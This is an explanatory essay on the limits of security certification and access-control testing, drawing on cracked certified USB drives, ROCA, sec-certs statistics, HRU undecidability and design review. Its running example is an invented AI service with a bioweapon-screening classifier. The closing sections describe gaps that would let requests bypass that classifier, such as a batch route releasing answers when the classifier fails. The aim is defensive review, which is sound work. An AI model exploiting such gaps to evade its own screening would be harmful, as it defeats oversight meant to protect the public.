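NIST told Nextgov that, based on its initial analysis, the flaw appeared to come from the software that authorises decryption, not the module it had certified. That would put the flaw outside the certification's scope. Verbatim took the same view, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cracked USB drives show NIST certification is not so secure*.

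The certificate for one of the Kingston drives weakens this defence. A TweakTown product listing links the DataTraveler BlackBox, one of the affected models, to NIST's *Certificate #929* (2008). According to its description, the module provides "user authentication and access control independent of the host software and hardware". A buyer could reasonably have concluded that the program on the computer didn't affect the drive's security.

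The module's security policy (Kingston, 2008) calculates the chance of guessing a password. Four characters drawn from 62 letters and digits give 62⁴ = 14,776,336 possibilities, and the module locks after at most 100 consecutive failures. An attacker's chance of guessing correctly before the lock is about 1 in 148,000, which is below the stated limit of 1 in 100,000. The calculation is correct, but it does not cover attackers who can get in without a password.

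A Common Criteria laboratory had also evaluated a SanDisk drive from one of the affected model lines, the CZ32. The Australasian Information Security Evaluation Program's *Certification Report* (2009), published less than three months before SySS's findings, certified the drive at EAL2 with an added procedure for handling reported flaws. The evaluators examined only the drive's circuit board, but they did cover its user authentication. The drive was supposed to compare the password with a stored reference and deny all access to the data unless the user had logged in.

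The laboratory concluded that the drive resisted an attacker with Basic attack potential. But according to the report's scope section, the evaluators "were unable to exercise login and logout related functions via the API". They had used an older software kit, and hardware differences prevented those functions from working. They could presumably still type passwords into the login window, but this would not have revealed the flaw, because the window would have accepted the right password and rejected wrong ones even with the flaw present.

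This looks like a flaw that the Common Criteria evaluators should have caught. The faulty program ran on the computer, outside the target of evaluation, but the drive itself was supposed to refuse anyone who hadn't authenticated, and it accepted a message that didn't prove the sender knew the password. The attack also seems easy enough to fall within the scope of an EAL2 evaluation. In the current scoring table, an expert with ordinary equipment scores 6 points, and adding a few days with a drive would probably have kept the total within the limit of 9.

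The FIPS validation is harder to classify. The flaw was outside its scope if the computer was supposed to decide when to unlock the drive, as NIST's statement implied, but within it if the module was supposed to decide, as the certificate's description suggested. NIST had not revoked the certificates when Nextgov reported the case in January 2010. NIST's *Certificate #1306* (2010), for a different Kingston drive, expressly excludes the software supplied with the drive. That makes the boundary much clearer to a buyer, but someone still needs to examine the excluded software.

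The invented AI service would have the same flaw if its app assigned each user's tier and the server accepted it without checking.

### ROCA, EUCLEAK and other flaws in certified chips

Makers of smart cards and similar chips generally seek deeper evaluations than makers of USB drives, so flaws in these chips are stronger evidence of the limits of certification. ROCA, a flaw made public in 2017, was in a software library that the chip manufacturer Infineon wrote to generate pairs of RSA keys. In each pair, the public key can be shared but the private key must stay secret. The library generated the keys in a way that let an attacker work out the private key from the public one.

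*sec-certs*, a 2023 study by Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues at Masaryk University, used certification documents to trace how far the library had spread. Two German chip certificates from 2012 list the vulnerable version, so it had been in certified products for about five years. The researchers' software linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found 119 others that refer to one of those 16. Some of the 119 may mention a vulnerable chip that the certified product does not contain.

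These certificates do not represent 16 independent searches for the flaw, let alone 135. A card maker builds on a certified chip so that the card's evaluators can rely on the chip's certificate. If the first laboratory misses a flaw in the key generation, later ones may have no reason to look there. A long list of certificates can therefore make a component look better examined than it is.

Shared components also make it hard to find out who is affected. Estonia's national identity cards had the flaw, but the government learned of it only at the beginning of September 2017, shortly before municipal elections in which people could vote online with the cards. In June, an Austrian e-health provider had sent all EU members a memo that listed two products by a company that had built on Infineon's chips, but did not mention Infineon. When Janovsky and colleagues traced the references from those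 two products, they reached two Infineon chips and over a hundred related certificates. Estonia's card was not among them because it used a different chip with the same library, so only someone who knew that the library was the common factor could have made the connection.

The chip certificates list the RSA library, so ROCA was within their scope. It is less clear whether the laboratories should have caught it. The public keys had a statistical pattern that allowed anyone to recognise a vulnerable product without opening the chip. An evaluator could in principle have found this pattern by generating a batch of keys. But noticing a pattern is much easier than working out how to recover a private key from it, and an evaluator might have judged it harmless. Outsiders can't settle the question because laboratories generally keep their methods and results confidential. Janovsky and colleagues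 recommend designing certification tests so that others can repeat them.

EUCLEAK, a second flaw in Infineon's certified cryptographic software, became public in 2024. It was a side-channel flaw, in which a chip leaks information about its secret key through physical effects such as timing or electromagnetic emissions. Smart card evaluators routinely look for such leaks, so it is hard to dismiss the flaw as outside the scope of evaluation.

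In Minerva, an earlier side-channel case, one flaw affected two certificates differently. The Athena IDProtect smart card used a separately certified Atmel library. The library's security target described secure functions and faster versions that lacked protection against certain side-channel attacks. The card's developers probably used the fast versions by mistake. The library's certificate was accurate, since nobody had promised that those versions were protected, but the card's evaluators could have found the problem by checking which functions the card used.

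### The record across thousands of certificates

Cases like these become known because somebody found a dramatic flaw, so they can't show how certified products fare in general. Shapiro made a related point in 2007, when he told Route Fifty, for its article *Under attack*, that the Common Criteria had no feedback loop for measuring and refining the process. By then he described evaluation as "no worse than any other inspection process", but not worth its cost on the evidence up to that point.

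The sec-certs project supplies some of the missing feedback. Janovsky and colleagues collected the records of 5,356 Common Criteria certificates (1,631 active and 3,725 archived) and compared them with the US National Vulnerability Database. Each entry in that database has a CVE number, which identifies a publicly known flaw, and a list of the affected products and versions.

Certificates and database entries rarely use exactly the same product names, so the researchers wrote software to match them. The software required identical manufacturers and agreeing version numbers, then accepted a match if the similarity between the product names was above a set threshold. Two of the researchers checked the results for 100 randomly chosen certificates and found that 89% of the matches were correct.

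They found at least one known vulnerability for 362 certificates. That is about 7% of all the certificates, but more than half of the only 684 that the software had matched to a product in the database. Neither share is a reliable estimate of how many certified products have flaws. The 7% figure assumes that every unmatched product has no flaws, while the higher figure leaves out products that nobody had entered in the database, perhaps because nobody had reported a flaw in them.

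About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product's certification date. The other 41% were already public by then, but the certified version may have included a patch, and certification documents often don't make this clear. In a clearer case, a developer used a maintenance update three years after certification to fix three vulnerabilities that had been public before the certificate was issued. Even at AVA_VAN.1, evaluators have to search public information, so it seems they should have caught these flaws, provided the flaws were within scope.

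The researchers read 25 maintenance updates for products with known vulnerabilities. In several, the developer argued that the flaw was outside the target of evaluation and gave the reasons in an impact analysis that the public can't see. In another, the developer left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the instructions to keep it switched off. Customers who had switched it on would have been using the product outside its certified configuration.

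Buffer overflows, in which a program writes beyond the memory set aside for it, were the most common flaw in certified products, and access control errors were the fourth most common. The pattern was similar in open-source projects, so certification evidently doesn't eliminate programmers' ordinary mistakes.

### Results by assurance level

If deeper evaluation works, products certified at higher levels might be expected to have fewer or less serious vulnerabilities. Janovsky and colleagues tested this with Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A negative value means products ranking higher on an assurance requirement tend to have fewer or less serious vulnerabilities. They counted only vulnerabilities disclosed while a product's certificate was valid, and measured severity by the standard CVSS score.

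| Assurance requirement | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| EAL as a whole | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Functional specification | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Configuration management capabilities | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Flaw remediation | 0.06 | 0.14 |

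The EAL had almost no correlation with the number of vulnerabilities, and the correlation was not statistically significant. The correlations with severity were clearer. The researchers call those with a magnitude of 0.24 to 0.35 strong, which seems overstated. A correlation of −0.28 accounts for about 8% of the variation in the rankings (0.28² ≈ 0.08). The severity figures also come from a much smaller sample, because a product without a known vulnerability has no average severity.

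The table is a poor guide to which requirements matter. Configuration management, which includes tracking versions and changes, correlates with lower severity about as strongly as vulnerability analysis does. Developers usually choose requirements in EAL packages, so a product with stricter vulnerability analysis tends to have stricter configuration management as well. Good record-keeping might prevent serious flaws, but the correlations can't separate its effect from that of vulnerability analysis.

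### Why the counts cannot show cause and effect

Developers of different kinds of product tend to seek different assurance levels. Suppose that most developers of simple network filters choose a high EAL, while most developers of large operating systems choose a lower one. The filters have far less code and fewer functions, so they will probably have fewer flaws, and perhaps less serious ones. Products certified at high levels would then have better records even if no evaluator had ever found a flaw. To remove this effect, researchers would need to compare products of similar type, size and age.

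Researchers also choose what to attack. A widely used operating system attracts many more of them than a product with a few hundred customers, so its vulnerability count is higher. A high EAL might deter researchers, which would lower the count, or attract those who want to publish a striking result, which would raise it.

An even more obvious problem is that the smart card industry doesn't use the CVE system as its main way of reporting flaws. Janovsky and colleagues therefore left smart cards out of their analysis by level, having found only two distinct vulnerabilities among all the certified cards, ROCA and a flaw that also affected Google's Titan security key. Leaving them out was sensible, but it removed a category in which deep evaluations are common. High levels are rare elsewhere. Of 186 certified products in a list published by Route Fifty, only five were above EAL4.

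Products that met the flaw remediation requirement had slightly more known vulnerabilities than products that did not. This may also reflect reporting, since a good procedure for handling reported flaws could easily add flaws to the database that other companies would leave unreported.

The counts also ignore the scope of each certificate, because the matching software treats every part of a product as if the evaluators had examined it. In one certificate for a network camera, the developer assumed that attackers had "no chance to connect any malicious devices into the local network", so the evaluators probably never tested the camera's network interface. A flaw there would count against the product in the sec-certs data, but it would not show how well the laboratory had done its work.

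These data also leave out most of the benefits of evaluation, because a flaw that a laboratory finds and the developer repairs before the product goes on sale may never receive a CVE number. A better study would count the flaws that laboratories found during evaluation and compare the products' later records with those of similar uncertified products. The laboratories have those counts but seldom publish them.

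## Why testing cannot rule out a way round an access control

Some flaws in certified products survived because evaluators missed them or did not have to look for them. But even a laboratory that did everything right could not prove by testing alone that nobody can get round an access control. Suppose the invented developer claims that no unauthorised user can reach the vetted tier's functions. One tester getting in from a public account would disprove the claim. If 2,000 attempts fail, the testers know only that those attempts didn't work on that version, and another attempt might still succeed.

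The best-known statement of this asymmetry comes from the Dutch computer scientist Dijkstra (1970), who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that program testing "can be used to show the presence of bugs ...". He argued from the example of a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications (about 18 million billion), at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. The computer would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its lifetime, but nobody knew which ones, so all of them had to be right. Dijkstra concluded that nobody could convincingly show the circuit to be correct while treating it as a black box, and that the only hope was to look at its structure.

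Testing can, however, rule out faults when the possible inputs are few enough to try them all. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a commentary on Dijkstra's remark, points out that testing every input can prove a function correct if its set of inputs is finite. Part of an access control can have few enough inputs to test this way.

### Counting the decisions in the invented service

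The invented service has three tiers and two routes. Suppose it also has five account states (new, active, locked, suspended and closed), 20 tools, and different rules in four regions. For each combination of tier, route, account state, tool and region, the access control has to decide whether the account may use the tool. That makes 3 × 2 × 5 × 20 × 4 = 2,400 single decisions.

A script that makes ten requests a second can test all 2,400 access decisions in four minutes, although somebody must first establish the right answer to each. If the service gets them all right, testing has shown that these decisions contain no errors, provided that nothing else affects them. If a server also relies on the saved result of a check from last Friday, the testers have left out a factor and have not shown that the decisions are free of errors.

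Users also take other actions before they request a tool, such as resetting a password, accepting an invitation or changing region. With ten possible actions, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 sequences of five. Any of these sequences could come before any of the 2,400 decisions, which makes 240 million cases. At one second each, testing them all would take over seven and a half years on one copy of the service, or about four weeks on 100 copies.

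A rich developer could therefore test all five-action sequences, but there is no particular reason to stop at five. There are 24 trillion sequences of ten actions, and testing them all would take one copy about 760,000 years. The count also leaves out delays between actions, two actions at the same moment, and any action or route that isn't on the testers' list. The developer can test every individual decision, but not every possible history of an account.

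### The access matrix and the safety question

Instead of trying sequences on the running service, an analyst can study the rules by which users gain and lose permissions. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, showed that this approach has limits too. They represented permissions as an access matrix, a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might use. Here is a small one for the invented service:

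| Account | Public chat | Laboratory planning tool |
|---|---|---|
| Asha, administrator at a vetted institute | use | use, manage |
| Ben, her colleague | use | none |
| Carl, a member of the public | use | none |

Commands change the table by adding or deleting rights, or by creating or removing rows and columns. A command may first check that certain rights are present. Suppose the service has two commands. The first lets anyone with "manage" over a tool give another account "use". The second lets anyone with "use" become a deputy and acquire "manage", so that work can go on when the administrator is away.

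Asha wants to give Ben access to the planning tool. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could then put "use" in a cell where she doesn't want it. Asha could give Carl access herself, so Harrison and colleagues suggest first deleting her row and the rows of anyone else she trusts not to pass on the right. Carl can still get in, because Ben can make himself a deputy and then give Carl "use". Each command looks reasonable on its own, and the software would be working as designed.

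The problem is easy to spot in this example, but Harrison and colleagues proved that the safety question is undecidable in general, so no procedure can answer it correctly for every set of commands and every starting table.

Their proof uses the Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape of unlimited length. No general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary Turing machine will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues showed how to build an access matrix that imitates any such machine:

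1. Each cell of the tape becomes an account. The symbol in the cell becomes a right that the account holds over itself.
2. Each account owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
3. A further right marks the cell that the machine is reading and the state the machine is in.
4. Each move of the machine becomes a command that deletes the old symbol and state and enters the new ones. If the machine needs more tape, the command creates another account.

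The right that stands for the final state appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. A procedure that could always answer the safety question could therefore always determine whether a machine reaches its final state, and it is known that no general procedure can do this.

This leaves an asymmetry like Dijkstra's. An analyst who tries all sequences of one command, then all sequences of two, and so on, will eventually find a leak if there is one. If there is none, the search never ends, and in the general case no formula gives a length at which the analyst can safely stop. Whether a leak exists is undecidable even for monotonic systems, in which nobody can take a right away, according to Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*.

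In their 1976 paper, Harrison and colleagues formally defined the question as whether a right could leak to anyone at all. A buyer is more likely to ask whether a particular account can get a particular right over a particular tool. Tripunitara and Li showed in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* that this narrower question is also undecidable. They also found two errors in the 1976 paper, neither of which affected its main result.

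### What undecidability does not imply

Even with this result, a particular system may be secure, and people may be able to prove it safe. Harrison and colleagues compared the problem to ambiguity in programming languages. No procedure can determine whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but most programming languages have grammars of a kind that people can prove unambiguous. They thought the result should not discourage people working on verifying operating systems, who had "undoubtedly" realised already that they would have to consider restricted or individual cases.

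Real computers also have room for only a limited number of accounts and files, so an analyst could in principle decide the safety question by examining every possible table. But the number of tables is enormous. Harrison and colleagues showed that even when no command can create anything, the question belongs to a class of problems that probably require exponential time to solve.

They also studied systems in which each command makes only one change to the table. For these systems the question is decidable, because the shortest leak can't be longer than a certain limit. The original proof wrongly assumed that deletions never matter, but Tripunitara and Li repaired it. Anyone who finds a leak in such a system can prove it with a short list of commands, but Harrison and colleagues thought that probably no method of proof can guarantee a similarly short proof that a system is safe. Even creating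 a file and recording its owner takes two changes, and they admitted that such systems were "not terribly realistic".

Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) presented a more useful restricted system in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*. They wrote that stories of "secure" systems being breached within hours were common, and that informal arguments often leave out ways that simple permissions can interact. Their take-grant model represents accounts and files as points, and rights as arrows between them. If a helpdesk account has the "take" right over Ben's account, it can acquire any of Ben's rights. If it has the "grant" right over Carl's account, it can give Carl any of its own rights. Other rules let accounts create new points and remove rights.

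With the take-grant rules, an analyst can tell from how the arrows in the diagram connect whether Carl could get access to the planning tool. The time this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the diagram, even though users can create any number of new accounts and files. But the rules are crude. A developer could not let the helpdesk take over Ben's billing rights without also letting it take over his access to the planning tool.

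Developers can therefore make the safety question easier to answer by choosing simpler rules. If only trained staff can move an account to another tier, and users can't pass on rights, an analyst can answer the question for the invented service in a few minutes. But customers would probably complain about having to contact the developer whenever a colleague joined.

### Policy, enforcement and complete mediation

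An answer to the safety question covers only the rules and assumes that the service follows them. To keep outsiders out of the vetted tier, the developer needs all three of the following.

A policy is correct if it gives access to the right people when the service follows it exactly. The deputy rule is a policy failure because it lets Ben admit Carl without breaking any rule.

Enforcement is correct when the code makes the decision the policy prescribes. If the policy excludes suspended accounts but a programmer forgot to add a check for suspension, the enforcement is wrong even though the policy is fine.

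Complete mediation means that every request goes through the access control. Suppose a nightly job copies results from the planning tool to a web address that anyone can open. Even if the account checks made all 2,400 decisions correctly, they would not protect those copies.

Testers can find enforcement errors by comparing the service's answers with a table derived from the policy. They will not notice the deputy rule, because Carl is listed in the table as allowed in. They also will not find the nightly copy unless somebody thinks to look there. A reference monitor, a small component through which every request must pass, makes complete mediation easier to check.

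Access controls also have little influence over what authorised people do with information. NIST's guide to the subject, *Verification and Test Methods for Access Control Policies/Models* (Special Publication 800-192; Hu, Kuhn and Yaga, 2017), gives an example in which Ann lets Bob read her file. Bob can then copy it and share the copy with anyone, without Ann's knowledge. A scientist with a vetted account could similarly e-mail the model's answers to a friend who has never had access to the service.

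### Checking the rules and the code

Hu and colleagues define a vulnerability as a condition in which the implemented rules give a different decision from the intended policy. They recommend writing the policy as a precise model and using a model checker, a program that searches the model's possible states for violations of stated requirements. When it finds a violation, it produces a counterexample, which for the invented service might be the sequence in which Ben becomes a deputy and admits Carl. NIST has since published further guidance on converting access control policies into models that a model checker can use.

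A model checker only checks the requirements that somebody has written down. To find gaps in them, Hu and colleagues deliberately introduce errors into the model and see whether any requirement fails. In their example, a university has two rules. Faculty may view or assign grades, and students may receive their final grades. There are three requirements:

- Students cannot assign final grades.
- Faculty can assign all grades.
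- Nobody can both assign and receive final grades.

If someone changes the first rule to deny faculty access, the second requirement fails. If someone changes the second rule so that students can't receive grades, all three requirements still hold. The requirements therefore detect one of the two errors, or 50%. Adding a requirement that students can receive their final grades raises this to 100%. Without this exercise, the university could have truthfully said that its policy passed every check, even though no check covered the second rule.

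After checking the model, testers still need to check the software that implements it. Confirming that the right people get access is easy, because only a limited number of rules grant it. Showing that nobody else gets access is much harder. Hu and colleagues say a system with 50 yes-or-no attributes would not be unusual, and such a system would have 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) possible combinations of values.

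Hu and colleagues reduce the number of tests by using the structure of the rules. Suppose there are five yes-or-no attributes, and the rules grant access for two particular combinations of three attributes. There are ten ways to choose three attributes from five, and eight ways to set each trio, which makes 80 three-way settings. Hu and colleagues cover the 78 that don't grant access with 14 tests, because each test sets all five attributes and so covers ten settings at once. The system should refuse access in all 14.

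Testers could also quickly try all 24 full combinations that should fail here. But the method saves much more work in larger systems, because the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes. Together with tests that should grant access, the method detects every fault that adds, removes or alters a condition involving up to three attributes. A fault involving four might escape unless the testers used a larger set of tests.

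This is a much stronger result than 2,000 unplanned attempts that failed. It still depends on the policy being correct, the list of attributes being complete and any faults being limited in complexity.

### How many factors it takes to cause a failure

If real faults usually involve only a few factors, testers can skip most combinations. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, studied how many conditions must coincide to cause a failure. If a microwave oven's controller fails only when the power is on "High" and the timer is at 20 minutes, the number is two.

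Kuhn and colleagues analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared the results with earlier studies. One of these examined 342 medical device recalls, 109 of which had enough detail to analyse. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of those flaws, and the most complex flaw took four conditions to trigger. In a study of an early web browser and web server, more than 70% of failures required only one or two conditions, and none required more than six. Across all the software they reviewed, the maximum was between four and six. NIST's *Our Research Program* reports that later work on thousands of failures found that all or nearly all involved no more than six variables.

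These findings support combinatorial testing, in which every combination of values for any few factors appears in at least one test. A device with 20 inputs and ten values for each has 10²⁰ possible settings. Covering every combination of values for any four inputs takes at least 10,000 tests, and Kuhn and colleagues estimate that 20,000 may be enough in practice. So few tests can be enough because each one covers a combination for all 4,845 groups of four inputs.

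For the invented service, testers could treat each of the five actions in a sequence as another factor, making ten factors in total. One factor has 20 values and five have ten, so covering every combination of values for any four factors would take at least 20 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 20,000 tests. Covering every combination for any six would take at least two million. Both figures are far below 240 million.

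However, Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events. It also works best when each factor has few distinct values. For something like a date or a file size, testers have to group values that they expect the software to treat alike, and grouping them wrongly can hide a fault. Testers also cannot know in advance how many factors the worst fault in a new system will involve, so Kuhn and colleagues suggest using the record of similar systems as a guide.

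### Accidental faults and deliberate attackers

The studies that Kuhn and colleagues reviewed concern ordinary failures, not attacks. Their finding partly applies to attackers too, because the number of conditions needed to trigger a fault doesn't depend on who triggers it. If a programmer forgot to check whether an account is suspended, a tester who tries a suspended account will find the same flaw an attacker would use. NIST describes combinatorial testing as especially effective for secure software.

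But an attacker has a reason to search for conditions that ordinary users would almost never produce, and may be able to try combinations automatically. A fault that requires eight unusual settings may go unreported for years, so it would be missing from the records behind the "no more than six" finding. That finding could partly reflect which faults people happen to notice.

Attackers can also use factors that the testers didn't list. The unlocking message alone was enough to open the encrypted USB drives, but a combinatorial test of passwords, settings and computers would not have included it.

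A dishonest programmer could also create a fault that combinatorial testing is very unlikely to find, such as a secret 20-character password that opens every account. If each character is a separate factor, triggering the fault requires 20 exact values at once. A test set that covers every combination of six characters would almost certainly not contain the whole password, but someone reading the code might notice it immediately.

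Combinatorial testing is therefore a good way to find accidental holes, including ones that attackers could use. But the failure data do not show that a determined attacker has no way into a system that passes all six-way tests.

### Why a text classifier has no permission table

These methods all need a correct result to compare with the system's result. For the account checks, the developer can specify in advance that a suspended public account must not reach the planning tool. If the service lets such an account in, everyone can agree that the service is wrong.

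The screening classifier has no such table. Its input is free text, and its policy might be to block "meaningful help with making a biological weapon". A question about growing bacteria could come from a student, a vaccine researcher or someone with bad intentions. Experts may disagree about whether an answer would be meaningful help, especially if the information is in textbooks. Testers may have to argue about the right decision before they can say whether the classifier got it wrong.

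There are also far too many possible inputs to test them all. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words. Most are nonsense, but the sensible ones are still far too many to try. Testers can't easily reduce them to a few groups either. They can often justify assuming that one suspended account represents all the others, but two text requests that mean the same thing to a person may get different decisions from the classifier. There is also no obvious list of factors to combine, since wording, language, context and the earlier conversation could all matter.

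Testers can measure how often a classifier agrees with expert labels on a set of example requests. If the set is a suitable random sample, they can also estimate the classifier's error rate on similar requests. Neither result rules out a wording that would get through.

Some parts of the system around the classifier do have an exact specification. The developer can require that every answer goes through the classifier before reaching a user, that a score above the threshold always blocks the answer, and that the service refuses the request if the classifier crashes. Testers can check these rules the same way they check the account rules. They can also send identical text through the app and the API and look for different decisions, which could reveal a fault even if nobody knows which decision is right. Even if the service passes all these tests, the classifier may approve a request that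 it should have blocked.

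## What a design review adds to testing

Someone who reads the invented service's list of scheduled jobs might discover in a morning that a nightly job leaves copies in the open. Testers who don't know about the job could send prompts for a year without coming across those copies.

In a design review, people examine how a system is meant to work by studying its documents, architecture or code. A test shows what happened to one request, but a route on an architecture diagram represents every request that could take it. If the route bypasses the account checks, the reviewer can tell that the service checks none of those requests, without guessing which one an attacker would send.

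The reviewer does have to find the line, which is hard when dozens of components make their own access decisions. Much of the early work on secure design was about avoiding that situation.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out what a panel of experts thought this would require. Operating systems of the time had over 100,000 instructions, nearly all of which ran with full privileges, so a mistake almost anywhere could give an attacker control of the whole system. Anderson thought it virtually impossible to validate such a system and saw no practical way to check every path it might take while running.

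His solution was to put the decisions about access in one place, which he called the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks whether the user behind it has permission, and for what (reading only, say, or writing as well). Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism that does this:

- It must be tamper-proof, since nobody can rely on a check that an attacker can alter.
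- The system must always invoke it, even for the operating system's own programs.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it until they are sure it is correct.

Always invoking the monitor amounts to complete mediation. Keeping the monitor small makes a convincing review possible, but developers have found it difficult to keep monitors small. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) revisit their 1974 security evaluation of Multics, an operating system designed for security from the start. Its privileged core took up about 628 kilobytes in 1973, which people then considered very large. In Security-Enhanced Linux, a later system from the National Security Agency, the security module and its example policy took up an estimated 1,767 kilobytes, not counting the rest of the Linux core.

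Anderson also wanted the operating system to have no more access than the user it was working for. In most systems of his day, a privileged service function couldn't identify its caller. The invented service could easily have the same problem. If the app calls the planning tool under the service's own account, the tool receives a request from a trusted component and can't detect that a member of the public is behind it.

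Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles, which reviewers can use as questions. Besides complete mediation, they include economy of mechanism (keep the design small and simple) and least privilege (give each part only the powers it needs). Fail-safe defaults means denying access unless a rule grants it, so an account that the rules don't cover gets none. Separation of privilege means requiring two parties to agree, such as having two employees approve each vetted organisation. Open design means that security should not depend on keeping the design secret, so a developer should be able to show the design to a reviewer without weakening security.

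Smith (2012) writes in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* that least privilege and separation of privilege have become staples of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation "have failed to thrive". Unfortunately, simplicity and complete mediation are the two that help a reviewer most.

### Reviewing the invented service

A reviewer of the invented service might start by marking its trust boundaries, the places where a request passes from something less trusted to something more trusted. One lies between customers' devices and the developer's servers, and another between the public web servers and the planning tool. A third lies between the developer's own staff and the live service, and it is easy to overlook because the staff drew the system diagram.

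Next, the reviewer lists every route to the model. The developer's website mentions the app and the API. Network rules, passwords held by other programs, and the bill for computing time may reveal others, since anything that uses the model has to connect to it and costs money to run. Suppose the reviewer finds three further routes. For each route, the reviewer asks where the service determines which tier applies, whether the classifier receives the model's answers, and what happens if the classifier stops working.

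| Route | Where the service decides the tier | Classifier sees answers? | If the classifier fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| App | Central gateway | Yes | Service refuses the request |
| API | Central gateway | Yes | Service refuses the request |
| Old API, kept for one large customer | The customer's software states the tier | Yes | Service refuses the request |
| Overnight batch jobs | Central gateway, at upload only | Yes | Service releases the answers after a delay |
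| Staff console | Nowhere; any employee has full access | No | Not applicable |

An engineer may have had a good reason to release the batch answers, such as customers complaining about failed jobs. But the 2,000 prompts in the invented test would have revealed the release only if somebody had used the batch route during the three weeks and the classifier had happened to fail then.

So far these are suspicions. The server behind the old API might look up the tier for itself and ignore what the customer's software states. The reviewer can turn each doubt into a short test on a copy of the service:

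- Check whether the old API lets a public account reach functions reserved for vetted ones.
- Withdraw an organisation's vetted status after it uploads a batch job, and see whether the job still runs.
- Switch off the classifier and see what happens to the batch answers.
- Use the staff console and ask the people who monitor the logs what they noticed.

Four tests chosen this way could easily teach the developer more than another 2,000 prompts through the app.

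### The flaw hypothesis method and Multics

Security testers know this procedure as the flaw hypothesis method. System Development Corporation, a US software company, developed it while attacking its clients' computers, and Linde was among those who described it in the 1970s. ATIS's glossary entry *flaw hypothesis methodology* gives the steps. Analysts study a system's specification and documentation and list the flaws it might have. They rank these by how likely each flaw is to exist, how easy it would be to exploit, and how much control it would give an attacker, then use the ranking to direct their attacks.

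Students who used the method on the Michigan Terminal System, a university operating system, wrote a report on every suspected flaw, including those they failed to confirm. These reports make a null result much more useful than a bare "found no bypass", because readers can see where the testers looked.

Karger and Schell worked in a similar way on Multics, using less than half of one person's time. They aimed to find one weakness in each of the hardware, the software and the operating procedures. Each time, they guessed at a weakness, verified it, practised the attack on a computer in Rome, New York, and then carried it out on the one at MIT.

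Multics arranged its programs in rings, with the most privileged in ring 0. Some programs ran in "master mode", in which the processor did not check permissions, and the original design kept them all in ring 0. To save time, the designers later moved one of them, which reported errors to users' programs, to the ring where those programs ran. They did not consider this a security problem, because users could enter the program only at its first instruction.

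Karger and Schell suspected the exception because it broke a rule of the design. The code had only needed to cope with mistakes by other ring 0 programs, but now it had to withstand hostile users. When they read it closely, they found that a user could make the code jump to another location while the permission checks were off. Their first attempt to exploit this crashed the computer because they were working from an out-of-date printout of the code, and the maintenance staff blamed the crash on a disk error.

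Karger and Schell found another flaw through the project's history. The designers had once locked a particular register so that ordinary programs couldn't change it, and later unlocked it. All the ring 0 code that relied on the lock then had to be found, but no one finished this audit. Karger and Schell correctly guessed that it had missed something.

### Experiments on reading and testing

*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985; journal version 1987) reports an experiment on whether people find more faults by reading code or by running it. The participants were 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students. Each looked for faults in three of four small programs, which contained 34 faults in total.

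They used three techniques. Code readers worked out what each part of a program did, combined these into a description of the whole, and compared it with the specification. Functional testers chose inputs from the specification and ran the program. Structural testers read the code and wrote tests until the tests had executed every statement.

| Group | Faults found | Faults found per hour |
|---|---|---|
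| Professionals | Code reading found most, then functional testing, then structural testing | Code reading highest; no difference between the others |
| One group of students | Code reading and functional testing level, both ahead of structural testing | No difference |
| Other group of students | No difference | No difference |

IfSQ's web page *Inspection is 80% faster than testing* cites this study and one other for its headline figure. The students found faults no faster by reading than by testing, so the figure is a poor guide to what any particular reviewer will achieve.

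Code readers also found more interface faults, which are mistakes in how one part of a program works with another, while functional testers found more control faults, such as taking the wrong branch. This is encouraging for design review, because ways round an access control often lie in the connections between components. Basili and Selby asked participants to estimate what percentage of the faults they had found. Code readers gave the most accurate estimates and functional testers the least accurate. If this holds for security work, people who have only run tests are worse judges of how much they have missed than people who have read the code.

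But these were ordinary mistakes in programs small enough for one person to understand, and there was no attacker. The participants also read code rather than architecture. The code had no comments, which probably put the readers at a disadvantage.

Austin, Holmgreen and Williams (2013), in *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*, looked for security flaws in three electronic health-record systems. They compared unplanned attacks by experienced testers, attacks that followed a written plan, an automated attack tool, and static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it. They checked the tools' findings by hand to remove false alarms. Austin, in *Improving the Security of Electronic Health Record Systems*, his 2011 master's thesis, gives these figures for two of the systems:

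| Technique | Tolven eCHR | OpenEMR |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned attacks | 0 vulnerabilities in 15 hours | 12 in 30 hours |
| Planned attacks | 37 in 67 hours | 63 in 67 hours |
| Automated attacks | 22 in 1 hour | 710 in 10 hours |
| Static analysis | 50 in 18 hours | 1,321 in 40 hours |

The hours are not really comparable, because those for the tools cover only the time people spent checking results, while each 67-hour figure includes the same 60 hours spent developing the plan. Static analysis also produced many false alarms, which made up 98% of its security findings in Tolven.

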